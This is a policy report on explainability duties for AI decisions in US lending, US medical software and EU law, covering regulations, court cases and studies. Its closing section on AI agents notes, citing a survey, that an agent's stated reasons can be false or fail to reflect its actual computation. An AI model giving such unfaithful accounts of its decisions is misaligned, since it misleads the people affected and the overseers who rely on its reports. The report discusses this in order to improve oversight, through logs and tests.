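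Neither calculation was designed to find out what would get her approved. If the lender accepts risks below 15%, fixing either flaw would be enough. If it accepts only risks below 11%, a longer history would get her approved by lowering her risk to 10%, but paying down her cards would only lower it to 12%, even though card use was the main reason for refusal under the second calculation. Regulation B does not require the lender to tell her which change would work.

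Switching facts one at a time can also create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years of credit history. The model still makes a prediction for such an applicant, though its training data included no similar cases, and that prediction affects the reasons given to real applicants. A regulator could make letters from different lenders more comparable by choosing one baseline and one way of handling related facts. It would then have to judge what applicants most need to know, which the current commentary leaves to lenders.

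### Trials on credit data

Lenders could avoid much of this with a simpler model, if it predicted as well. The 2018 competition that Rudin cites tested this. FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, released anonymised records of about 10,000 applicants for loans secured on their homes, with 23 facts about each. Entrants had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and explain their predictions.

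Rudin's team at Duke built the interpretable model that matched the black boxes. The team sorted the 23 facts into ten groups, calculated a risk score for each group, and combined the ten scores into one. A team from IBM won first prize with an approach that was also interpretable, based on short logical rules.

The result is good evidence that lenders can give exact reasons without losing accuracy on data like these. But credit specialists had already condensed each person's borrowing history into a few informative figures. One of the 23 facts was itself a risk estimate from an outside source, so even the transparent models used a number that nobody could explain. A lender working from raw bank transactions might find a larger gap in accuracy between simple and complex models.

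FinRegLab, a research organisation in Washington, and researchers at Stanford examined the other option, which is to keep the complex model and explain it. In their 2022 study, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, they tested tools from seven companies, as well as open-source methods, on models for approving credit cards. In one kind of test, they changed the facts that a tool had named and checked whether the model's prediction changed as expected. Some tools identified facts that drove refusals, in complex models as well as simple ones, but quality varied widely and no tool was best on every test.

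This supports the CFPB's 2022 position that a lender has to validate its explanations. It also counts against the view that complex models can never meet the duty. But a tool can pass tests like these and still leave open the choice of baseline.

### What bank examiners asked about the model

Bank examiners, unlike applicants, can inspect the model behind a refusal letter. Starting in 2011, they used guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7, concerned "model risk", the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused.

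Under SR 11-7, banks were expected to check that their models were conceptually sound, monitor them in use, and compare their predictions with what happened. Checking conceptual soundness meant reviewing the design, including the evidence for the method and variables and whether they fitted published research and industry practice. The reviewers had to be independent of the developers and have enough expertise and standing to force changes. A good record of predictions was therefore not supposed to be enough. Banks could still use neural networks, but a model was harder to defend if its reviewers couldn't understand it.

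On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded several related documents, including 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps conceptual soundness and the independent challenge to developers. It states that risk rises with a model's complexity. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, it explicitly suggests "interpretability measures" as one of several options that may be more practical, including comparison with other models.

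The scope and force of the guidance changed more than its content. The agencies expect it to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with unusually complex models may also need it. It contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which acts with some independence, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other machine-learned models, including most of those that score credit applications.

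The OCC announced in the same bulletin that the agencies would soon ask for public comment on model risk, and on banks' use of AI in particular. *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report published by CNA in June, still described this request as planned. Examiners had meanwhile begun asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending. The FDIC later published its own request for comment, but it concerns examinations of banks' information technology, as FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* explains.

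The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic systems, which the document calls "super intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI. Examiners can score each use of a system on several factors, including explainability. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the test for explainability is whether someone can trace an output to a rationale that satisfies legal duties such as denial notices. Real-time credit decisions appear in the highest of four risk tiers, and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* says that conventional validation may not be enough for a system that can answer the same question differently each time.

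That inconsistency is a serious problem for denial letters. If a language model refuses an applicant and then writes an explanation, the explanation is another output of the model and may not describe what led to the refusal. The lender would have to show that the stated reasons were the real ones, and the tests that FinRegLab used assume a model that gives a steady numerical score. But the OCC's framework creates no new requirements, and Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

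### Whether looser supervision was a mistake

The banking industry welcomed the April guidance. In the ABA Banking Journal (2026), Rob Nichols, the head of the American Bankers Association, called the changes necessary and practical, and noted that the old guidance predated generative AI. There is a reasonable case for the changes. A small bank with a standard points score doesn't need the same review as a large bank with thousands of models, and in 2025 the OCC had to clarify that community banks needn't validate every model annually. Rules written for statistical models could also lead examiners to demand a theory of why a language model works, which nobody has. If that kept banks from using better models, some creditworthy people would go without loans.

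Critics object that the agencies left out the systems that most need attention. An article in American Banker argued that bankers must now settle many of the hard questions about AI themselves. In October 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged the agencies to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* shows that her main worry was AI-related risk outpacing supervision, rather than credit decisions. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

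Examiners can still cite a bank for giving applicants false reasons for refusing credit, because that violates the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. But the new guidance gives them less basis to act before a letter with false reasons goes out, when a bank can't explain its model but no one has yet found a false reason. Finding a false reason takes the kind of testing that good model validation would have included. The gap is wider for lenders that aren't banks, which the federal guidance never covered.

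States may take over some of this work. In September 2026 the umbrella group for state bank supervisors published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners can use to inspect AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Their examiners could ask a lender which baseline it uses to choose its reasons for refusing credit, and whether it has checked those reasons against the model.

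## Medical software: an exemption for reviewable advice and a disclosure rule under repeal

A doctor or nurse usually sees medical software's advice and can overrule it before it affects the patient, whereas a refused borrower learns the reasons after the lender has decided. Two federal policies are meant to make the clinician's check effective. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate certain advisory software as a medical device if clinicians can review the basis for its advice. A separate rule requires companies that sell electronic health record software to publish facts about the predictive tools they include, until 28 December 2026.

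### The exemption for advice a clinician can review

Software that helps diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device. Its developer often needs the FDA's permission to sell it, usually by showing that it is as safe and effective as a device already on the market. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted software that meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
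2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations that such software presents".

The fourth condition's stated purpose is that the developer must not intend the professional to "rely primarily on any of such recommendations" when deciding about a patient. The condition therefore depends on what the developer intends and makes possible, and it does not require proof that clinicians actually review the advice.

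How much a clinician must be able to see depends on how the FDA interprets the exemption. In a 2017 draft, the agency expected clinicians to be able to reach the same recommendation on their own, a test that a large neural network would almost certainly fail. The final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), is easier to satisfy. It recommends that developers state the software's purpose and intended patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. The software should also flag missing or unusual data for the individual patient. "Machine learning" is an acceptable name for the method. Most of this is documentation, and a developer could supply much of it even if nobody understood how the model produces its recommendations.

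The FDA read the third condition more strictly. In its 2022 guidance, it took "recommendations" to mean options for the clinician to weigh, so software that gave one specific diagnosis, or a risk score for a named disease, didn't qualify even if the clinician could follow every step. The agency also excluded software for urgent decisions, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough thought. An industry group, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, petitioned the FDA in 2023 to withdraw the guidance, arguing that it went beyond the statute. The FDA partly relaxed the guidance in January 2026. If only one option makes clinical sense, the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that presents that option alone, provided it meets the other conditions.

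A program might help a family doctor choose a drug for high blood pressure. It reads the patient's diagnoses, allergies and kidney results from her record and lists the drugs that a national guideline recommends for someone like her. It links each suggestion to the relevant passage and warns that her last potassium test is two years old. The program should qualify for the exemption because it analyses no image or signal and the doctor has time to open the guideline and disagree.

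A sepsis alert should not qualify for the exemption. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which a few hours' delay can matter. The alert software recalculates each hospital patient's risk as new vital signs and test results arrive, and notifies a nurse when the risk passes a threshold. The FDA's guidance gives such alerts as an example of a device. Publishing the formula wouldn't change that, because the nurse has to act before she could review it. But hospitals used sepsis alerts for years without FDA authorisation, and the agency authorised its first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis only in 2024.

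The first condition also limits how far the exemption can encourage interpretable AI. A model that reads chest X-rays is a device however clearly its output is explained, so its developer gains nothing under the exemption by making it easier to follow. The exemption is available only for advice that is not time-critical and is based on recorded facts. Rudin, who proposed banning black boxes that a simple model can match, expects simple models to do well in roughly these cases anyway.

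In return, patients lose the protection of an FDA review before an exempt product goes on sale. That loss may be smaller than it sounds. Fewer than 2% of the AI devices the FDA has cleared had support from randomised trials, according to *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, an opinion article in The Regulatory Review by the founder of a technology company. The article also cites a 2025 analysis in which most of the public summaries that manufacturers file for clearance lacked details such as sample sizes.

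### What the 31 source attributes disclose

The second policy came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs a federal certification programme for health record software. Its HTI-1 rule, completed in December 2023, covered any tool that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification or recommendation. Mondaq's *ONC final rule on health data technology and interoperability focuses on AI* gives the examples of predicting whether an image shows a malignant tumour or whether a patient is at risk of sepsis. It says that language models would probably count too if they supported decisions.

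Record companies didn't have to offer such tools, as Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains. Those that did had to give users 31 facts about each one, known as source attributes, by the end of 2024. They fall into nine groups:

| Group | Number | What the developer states |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who built and funded the tool, and what it produces |
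| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users, and its role in the decision |
| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid, and known risks and limits |
| Development | 4 | Whose data trained it, and whether inputs include facts such as race |
| Fairness | 2 | Steps taken to make the output fair and reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested it on outside data, where and how |
| Performance | 5 | Measured accuracy and fairness, and any studies of outcomes |
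| Maintenance | 4 | How the developer monitors accuracy and fairness over time |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates it and corrects faults |

The software had to give users access to this information in plain language, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Developers could mark some entries as unavailable, including those on external validation. They also had to assess and reduce the risks of each tool they supplied.

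None of the 31 attributes shows how the tool turns its inputs into an output. A doctor could learn from them that a sepsis model uses age and blood pressure, but not why it gave a particular patient a high score. The attributes amount to a standard model card, and ONC used that name for them.

A model card can still expose serious faults. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a sepsis model sold by Epic, a leading health record company, on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. At the threshold tested, the model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. It also ranked patients by risk much less well than the developer had reported, with an AUC of 0.63 instead of 0.76 to 0.83. If a model card had left "external validation" blank, a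 hospital would have had good reason to run a test like this before buying.

Knowing what a model predicts can be just as useful. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that selected patients for extra care. The software used predicted healthcare costs as a measure of medical need. Black patients tended to cost less than equally sick white patients because they had less access to care, so the software underestimated how ill they were. Correcting this would have raised the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. A reader could have suspected the problem from an accurate description of the output, without seeing the model's calculations.

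### Why record companies wanted certification

Certification is voluntary, but companies that sell health record systems in the United States practically need it. Hospitals and doctors must use certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects how much Medicare pays them, as National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* describes. By 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified record system, according to survey data in Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC could therefore reach almost every hospital by making disclosure a condition of certification.

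However, the duty covered only tools that came with certified software. A hospital could buy a similar sepsis model from a company outside the programme and receive no source attributes.

The disclosures overlapped heavily with the information the FDA wants from developers who claim the Cures Act exemption. Both cover intended use, inputs, training data and validation. A health-record company that wants the exemption will still have a reason to document most of this after the ONC duty ends. The FDA's guidance has no equivalent for administrative software, which isn't a medical device. One such tool, at the University of California San Francisco, predicted which patients would miss appointments so that clinics could double-book their slots. Poorer and marginalised patients were double-booked more often than others.

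### The case for repeal and the objections

ONC was still promoting the disclosures in late 2024, when its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to tell their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!" On 29 December 2025, ONC proposed abolishing the disclosures. The proposal, HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and cut down seven others, including the one that contained the source attributes.

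ONC gave four reasons, which the California Department of Justice (2026) quoted and disputed in a letter from Attorney General Rob Bonta. ONC argued that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes, and that there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened or changed one. It had found no research showing that the disclosures helped hospitals evaluate AI. Certified companies complained that competitors outside the programme didn't face the same duty. ONC also expected that lifting the burden would encourage innovation.

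Bonta's reply to the first point drew on an inquiry into hospital algorithms that his office had begun in 2022. Many hospitals reported that they relied on the seller's assurance that a tool was unbiased and had little insight into how the seller had built it. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of some 150 respondents rated transparency as important. That is weak evidence that people use model cards, because they can value transparency and never open one. It is more persuasive that the coalition had introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems.

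The Regulatory Review article makes a better argument against ONC's first reason by contending that bedside clinicians were never the main audience. Purchasing officers and safety committees needed the information to compare products and check them later. A committee might read a card once before buying a tool for a thousand nurses, so the number of clicks is a poor measure of the card's value. The duty had also been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to end it, which left little time to study its effects.

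ONC's complaint about unequal treatment is harder to dismiss, because if only certified companies have to publish their tools' weaknesses, a hospital may prefer a competitor that has disclosed nothing. Bonta answered that ONC shouldn't set its standards by the "lowest common denominator", and that its certificate influences the whole market. The unequal treatment is a reason to want disclosure from more companies, but ONC can't require it of those that don't seek its certificate.

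The letter also warns that hospitals will find it harder to obey other laws. Under a federal rule against discrimination in healthcare, they must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs such as race, sex or disability. The source attributes showed which tools did so. Without them, a hospital has to ask the seller, which may treat the information as a trade secret.

ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The American Hospital Association supported much of the deregulation but wanted to keep the decision support rules unchanged. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that most comments on the model cards opposed removing them.

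These objections failed, although ONC backed down on much of the rest of the plan. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removes 14 criteria instead of the proposed 34, but abolishes every source attribute and the duty to manage the tools' risks. Both changes take effect on 28 December. ONC again relied on developers' reports that most clinicians had not engaged with the information. The government estimates the whole rule will save about $1.55 billion, a figure that covers far more than the AI disclosures. ONC assumes companies will invest their savings in new technology, so hospitals have little reason to expect lower prices that would help pay for their own checks.

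Hospitals can still demand the same 31 facts in their contracts. A large hospital system with its own AI committee probably will, but a small rural hospital has less expertise and bargaining power. The agency could also return to the subject in its next rule, HTI-6, which may appear before the end of 2026. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) says it is unclear whether new transparency duties will follow.

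### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

The Cures Act exemption rests on the assumption that clinicians who can review a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested a version of this assumption with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

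Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be the cause. They first worked without AI and then saw predictions for six patients, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw an explanation, which was a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model.

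Without AI, participants diagnosed 73.0% of cases correctly. The predictions changed their accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models hurt participants' performance far more than the accurate model helped it, and heat maps didn't reliably prevent the harm. Among participants shown a biased prediction, those who also saw a heat map did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Heat maps may therefore have helped modestly, but they are unlikely to have undone most of the damage. About two-thirds of the participants hadn't known that AI models could be systematically biased in this way, so better training might have helped.

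A heat map is also a poor kind of explanation, because it shows which area of an image influenced the model's output, but not what the model inferred from it. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) compared two other kinds among 220 physicians reading chest X-rays. Some saw the suspicious area marked on the patient's own image, and others saw similar images from earlier patients. Physicians who saw the marked area were correct more often when the AI was right (92.8% of the time, versus 85.3% with comparison images), but not when it was wrong (23.6% versus 26.1%).

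In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (2025), Hur and colleagues measured how far 63 clinicians moved towards an AI's advice on how much blood to prepare for patients before surgery. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), the clinicians averaged 0.50 with the advice alone. The average rose to 0.61 with a chart of Shapley values, the method that lenders use to find reasons for refusals, and to 0.73 when the researchers added an explanation in clinical language. The explanations made the AI more persuasive, which is good for patients only when the AI is more accurate than the clinician.

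The other study, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* by Nicolson and colleagues, had ten clinicians estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw a model's estimate. It fell further, to 14.3 days, when they also saw an explanation, but with so few participants that improvement could be due to chance. Some clinicians did worse with the explanation than without it.

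All four studies used test cases, so none measured harm to patients. A specialist who has worked with the same tool for a year may read its explanations more critically. But the results resemble those of the apartment-pricing experiments, in which people who could see a model's formula were no better at correcting its worst mistakes. The four studies' results give the FDA good reason to ask developers for evidence that clinicians catch errors, instead of assuming they will because the software shows the basis for its advice.

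### A seizure score that doctors can add up

In these studies, a complicated model came with separate explanations. The 2HELPS2B seizure score, which Rudin mentioned to the Senate, is simple enough to need none. Seizures in seriously ill patients often produce no visible movement. Doctors can detect these seizures only with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and hospitals have too few machines and specialists to monitor everyone for days.

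A doctor gives two points for brief bursts of rhythmic activity and one point for each of five other findings. Four of these are patterns in the recording, such as abnormal discharges that repeat faster than twice a second, and the fifth is a previous seizure. The total corresponds to a risk:

| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizure | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

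Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) introduced the score in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*. They built it with an algorithm that searches for the best small set of whole-number points, much as CORELS searches for the best short list of rules. On data from 5,427 recordings, the score reached an AUC of about 0.82, and its predicted risks differed from the observed ones by 2.7 percentage points on average.

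A second study, *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk Prediction* (2020), checked the score on 2,111 further recordings from several hospitals. It supported monitoring patients who score 0 for only one hour, because their remaining seizure risk is below 5%. Patients who score 1 need about 12 hours, and those who score 2 or more need at least 24. The score's developers estimate that hospitals using it have cut monitoring time per patient by about 64%, which lets them monitor 2.8 times as many people with the same equipment. This estimate doesn't come from a randomised trial, and it doesn't measure whether patients recovered better.

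A doctor who doubts the total can check each finding against the recording. She can also see what the score leaves out, such as a drug that the patient received an hour ago. This transparency is limited, though, because specialists must first identify the patterns, and they don't always agree on them.

Researchers including Rudin have since built a neural network for that earlier step. It classifies a stretch of EEG and shows the doctor similar examples from past patients. In a test described in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns* (Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the accuracy of eight medical professionals rose from 47% to 71% when they used it. The test didn't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the prediction.

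The Cures Act does little to encourage either invention. Doctors can work out 2HELPS2B by hand, so it doesn't need an exemption for software. The network analyses a signal from a monitoring device, so it doesn't meet the first condition of the exemption. Its developers would face the same FDA process even if it showed no examples.

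## European duties to explain AI decisions

The European Union has kept its duties to explain AI but postponed most of them, while the US government is abolishing its disclosure rule for health record software. The EU duties are the most developed binding duties of this kind, so they give some idea of what a US federal mandate might look like. They come from two laws. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems much as other laws regulate products. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights over what organisations do with their personal data.

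### Three articles of the AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring or law enforcement. Others are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer, so a bank that buys a credit model is a deployer.

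*Article 13*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, tested accuracy and foreseeable risks. Most of this information would fit on a model card. The instructions must cover the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which allows for systems that can't explain their output at all.

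"Interpret" could mean very little here, since a bank can interpret a score of 620 as a 10% risk of default without knowing how the model produced it. *Recital 72*, part of the Act's introductory text, sets a more ambitious aim that deployers should understand how the system works. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties of their own.

*Article 14* covers the people who supervise a system in use. The provider must enable them to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a modest remedy given how much biased predictions misled hospital clinicians. The article does not require the provider to show that supervisors catch errors.

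One part of Article 14 is much easier to check. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the deployer can't act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for police, migration and border work where two checks would be disproportionate.

*Article 86* gives people the right to ask a deployer to explain a decision based on an Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right doesn't cover critical infrastructure or Annex I products, and it applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

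An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already contains a similar right. But the GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 also applies when a person uses the AI's output to make the decision, which matters for hiring because a manager usually makes the final decision. The consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 does not set this test, and a deployer might try to comply with an explanation as brief as an American credit refusal letter.

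None of the three articles bans a type of model for being opaque. The Act prohibits particular practices, such as harmful manipulation and some kinds of social scoring. A provider can sell a large neural network for a high-risk use without showing, as Rudin would require, that no simple model does as well. A 2026 amendment lists the technologies that outside assessors may apply to examine, including rule-based expert systems, generative AI and "Agentic AI".

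### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to apply to Annex III uses on 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. Lawmakers delayed the duties mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Without the delay, providers would have had to make their systems "sufficiently transparent" before there was an agreed way to show that they were.

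The postponement covers Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the provisions that were neither postponed nor already in force began to apply on 2 August 2026. People have therefore formally had the right to an explanation under Article 86 since that day.

In practice, the Article 86 right to an explanation may cover very few systems. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are among the postponed parts, so a deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. The amended Act also has a grace period. If a high-risk system was already on the market before the high-risk duties start, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design later changes significantly. Read literally, this excludes every Annex III system now in use from Article 86 as well. A court might read the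 grace period more narrowly, since lawmakers chose not to postpone Article 86.

The grace period also gives providers a reason to release opaque systems early. If a company sells one unit of a recruitment system in November 2027, it can keep selling the system without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

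### The refused phone contract

The GDPR right is therefore more useful for now. The leading case on it is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, it said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that showed very good credit, although its assessment had led to the refusal.

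An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken the law by not giving her meaningful information, or at least by not justifying its failure to do so. The City of Vienna then declined to enforce the judgment because it thought the company had already told her enough. She went to court again, and a court-appointed expert said she should receive at least her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have earned the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

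The Court of Justice held instead that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how. One suitable method could be to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which Regulation B doesn't require of American lenders.

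The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, but a customer can't verify it if the formula is secret. The Court therefore requires a company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or other people's data to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

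A federal law could copy this procedure. It would let someone compare the stated reasons with the model without publishing the model. But the authority would need staff able to make the comparison. The Austrian court had to appoint an expert just to work out what to ask for.

### Why a simple explanation can't always be right

The Court wants explanations to be both concise and true to what the company did. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that these aims can conflict. The core of the argument is short:

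1. A model is a function that gives an output for every possible input.
2. An explanation is a second function, which people can understand and which also gives an output for every input.
3. The complexity of a function is the length of the shortest computer program that computes it (its Kolmogorov complexity).
4. If the explanation matches the model on every input, the two are the same function and have the same complexity.
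5. An explanation that is less complex than the model must therefore differ from it on at least one input.

Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income, apart from a long list of exceptions that together affect 2% of applicants. The explanation "we refuse people whose debts exceed 40% of income" is much shorter than the model because it leaves out the exceptions, so it is wrong for that 2%.

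Rao also shows that few functions have short programs. If a bank records ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are 1,024 combinations of facts and 2^1024 ways to approve some combinations and refuse the rest. Fewer than 2^101 of these ways can have a program of 100 bits or less, so almost none has an exact explanation that short. Real credit models differ from random choices among these because they pick up regular patterns, such as missed payments raising the risk, and regular patterns have shorter descriptions.

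Even when a model's output changes smoothly with its inputs, the length of an accurate explanation can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A table that divides each input into ten bands needs 100 entries for two inputs and 10 billion for ten. Greater precision enlarges the table less when there are few inputs. With two, doubling the number of bands only quadruples the number of entries.

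Rao concludes that no regulation can achieve unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error all at once. A law requiring a simple and completely accurate explanation of every model would in effect ban complex models, even if its drafters did not intend to.

The proof depends on some strong assumptions. It uses program length as a measure of how hard something is to understand, but a long list of plain rules can be easier to follow than a short program. No general method can calculate this length, so a regulator couldn't use it as a legal limit. The size of a network is also a poor guide to whether the theorem matters in a given case. A network with a billion parameters may have learned a rule that fits on three lines, and those lines could explain it exactly. The unavoidable error may also fall on an input that never occurs in practice.

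A law can also avoid the conflict by allowing some error. If a regulator accepted explanations that predict the model's decision for at least 95% of applicants, the bank's debt rule would pass, since it does so for 98%. But if a minority group makes up 4% of applicants, an explanation could be wrong about every one of them and still pass. The regulator would do better to set an error limit for each important group as well as for applicants as a whole.

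Another option is to explain only one decision. Rao shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it has to be accurate only near a particular case. For example, a bank might tell an applicant, "we would have approved you if your debts had been €2,000 lower." The bank can confirm that this is exactly true, however complicated the model is, by running the model on the actual application and on the same application with €2,000 less debt.

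This is close to the Court's suggestion in the Austrian case, so it is possible to comply with the ruling. It is also possible to comply with Articles 13 and 86, which require sufficient transparency and an explanation of the main elements of a decision. But many such statements can be true of the same refusal, and a bank could choose one that doesn't help the applicant, such as "we would have approved you if you were ten years older". A rule could require the bank to name at least one change the applicant could realistically make, where one exists.

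### Agents that act in many steps

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that plans a task and carries it out with tools such as databases and email. The European Commission advises that agents are not a separate category under the AI Act, so the ordinary rules cover them, including the high-risk duties when an agent has a high-risk use. General-purpose agents are harder to classify because customers can use them for almost anything. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes draft guidance under which the provider of an agent platform takes on the high-risk duties unless its technical documents, marketing and contracts all consistently exclude high-risk uses.

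Suppose a city uses an AI agent to process claims for housing benefit. The agent reads a claimant's documents, looks her up in a tax register, calculates her income, asks an official to approve the result, and sends a refusal. Its stated reason is that her income is too high. That reason accurately describes the last step, but the register had returned the record of another woman with the same name. Neither the claimant nor the official could discover the mistake from the written reason, but a record of the search and its result would show it.

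The written reason may also be false. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents, lists ways that agents fail, including missing audit trails and stated reasoning that doesn't reflect the underlying computation. Errors can build up over many steps, and agents often work for long stretches between human checks.

A regulator would probably learn more about an agent's decision from a log than from an explanation written by the model. The log should contain what the agent read at each step, every tool call and its result, and each human approval. The AI Act already provides some basis for this, because high-risk systems must keep logs and Article 13 requires their instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect and interpret the logs. But a log shows only what the agent did, not what would have changed the result. To find that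 out, the city could rerun the agent on the same documents with one fact altered, repeating the test several times because the agent may not act the same way each time.

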